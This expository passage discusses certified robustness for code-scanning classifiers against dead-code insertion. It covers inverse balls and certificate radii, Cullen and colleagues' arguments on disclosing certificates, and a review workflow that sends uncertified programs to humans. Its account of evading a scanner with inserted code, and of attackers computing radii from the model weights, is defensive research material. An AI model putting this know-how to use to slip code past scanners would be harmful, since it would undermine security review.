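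When edits are not symmetric, this reply depends on their direction. If an attacker inserts dead code, the original is the received program with some code deleted, so the received program needs a certificate against deletions. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set of possible originals the inverse ball.

This can make certification easier. In the earlier example of random deletion, with 90% of the tokens deleted and 99% of the votes in agreement, the radius was 6 against insertions and 37 against deletions. If a received program gets that level of agreement, inserting up to 37 tokens cannot have changed its label. The dead statement used for `count_big` adds 11 tokens, so the certificate covers three such statements. It is still hard to get 99% agreement when each vote is based on a tenth of the tokens.

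On the second argument, Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This helps for a model behind an interface, but anyone who has the weights can calculate the radius. The third argument concerns how people describe and use certificates. Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is still better than none, and answer that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. How often this happens depends on users, and they cite no measurements of it for certified models.

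Their conclusion about missing certificates suggests a modest use for certificates in code review. A team could accept a scanner's "safe" label only when a certificate covers the expected edits, and send all other programs to a slower analysis or a human reviewer. Certified programs would still need occasional checks for ordinary mistakes.
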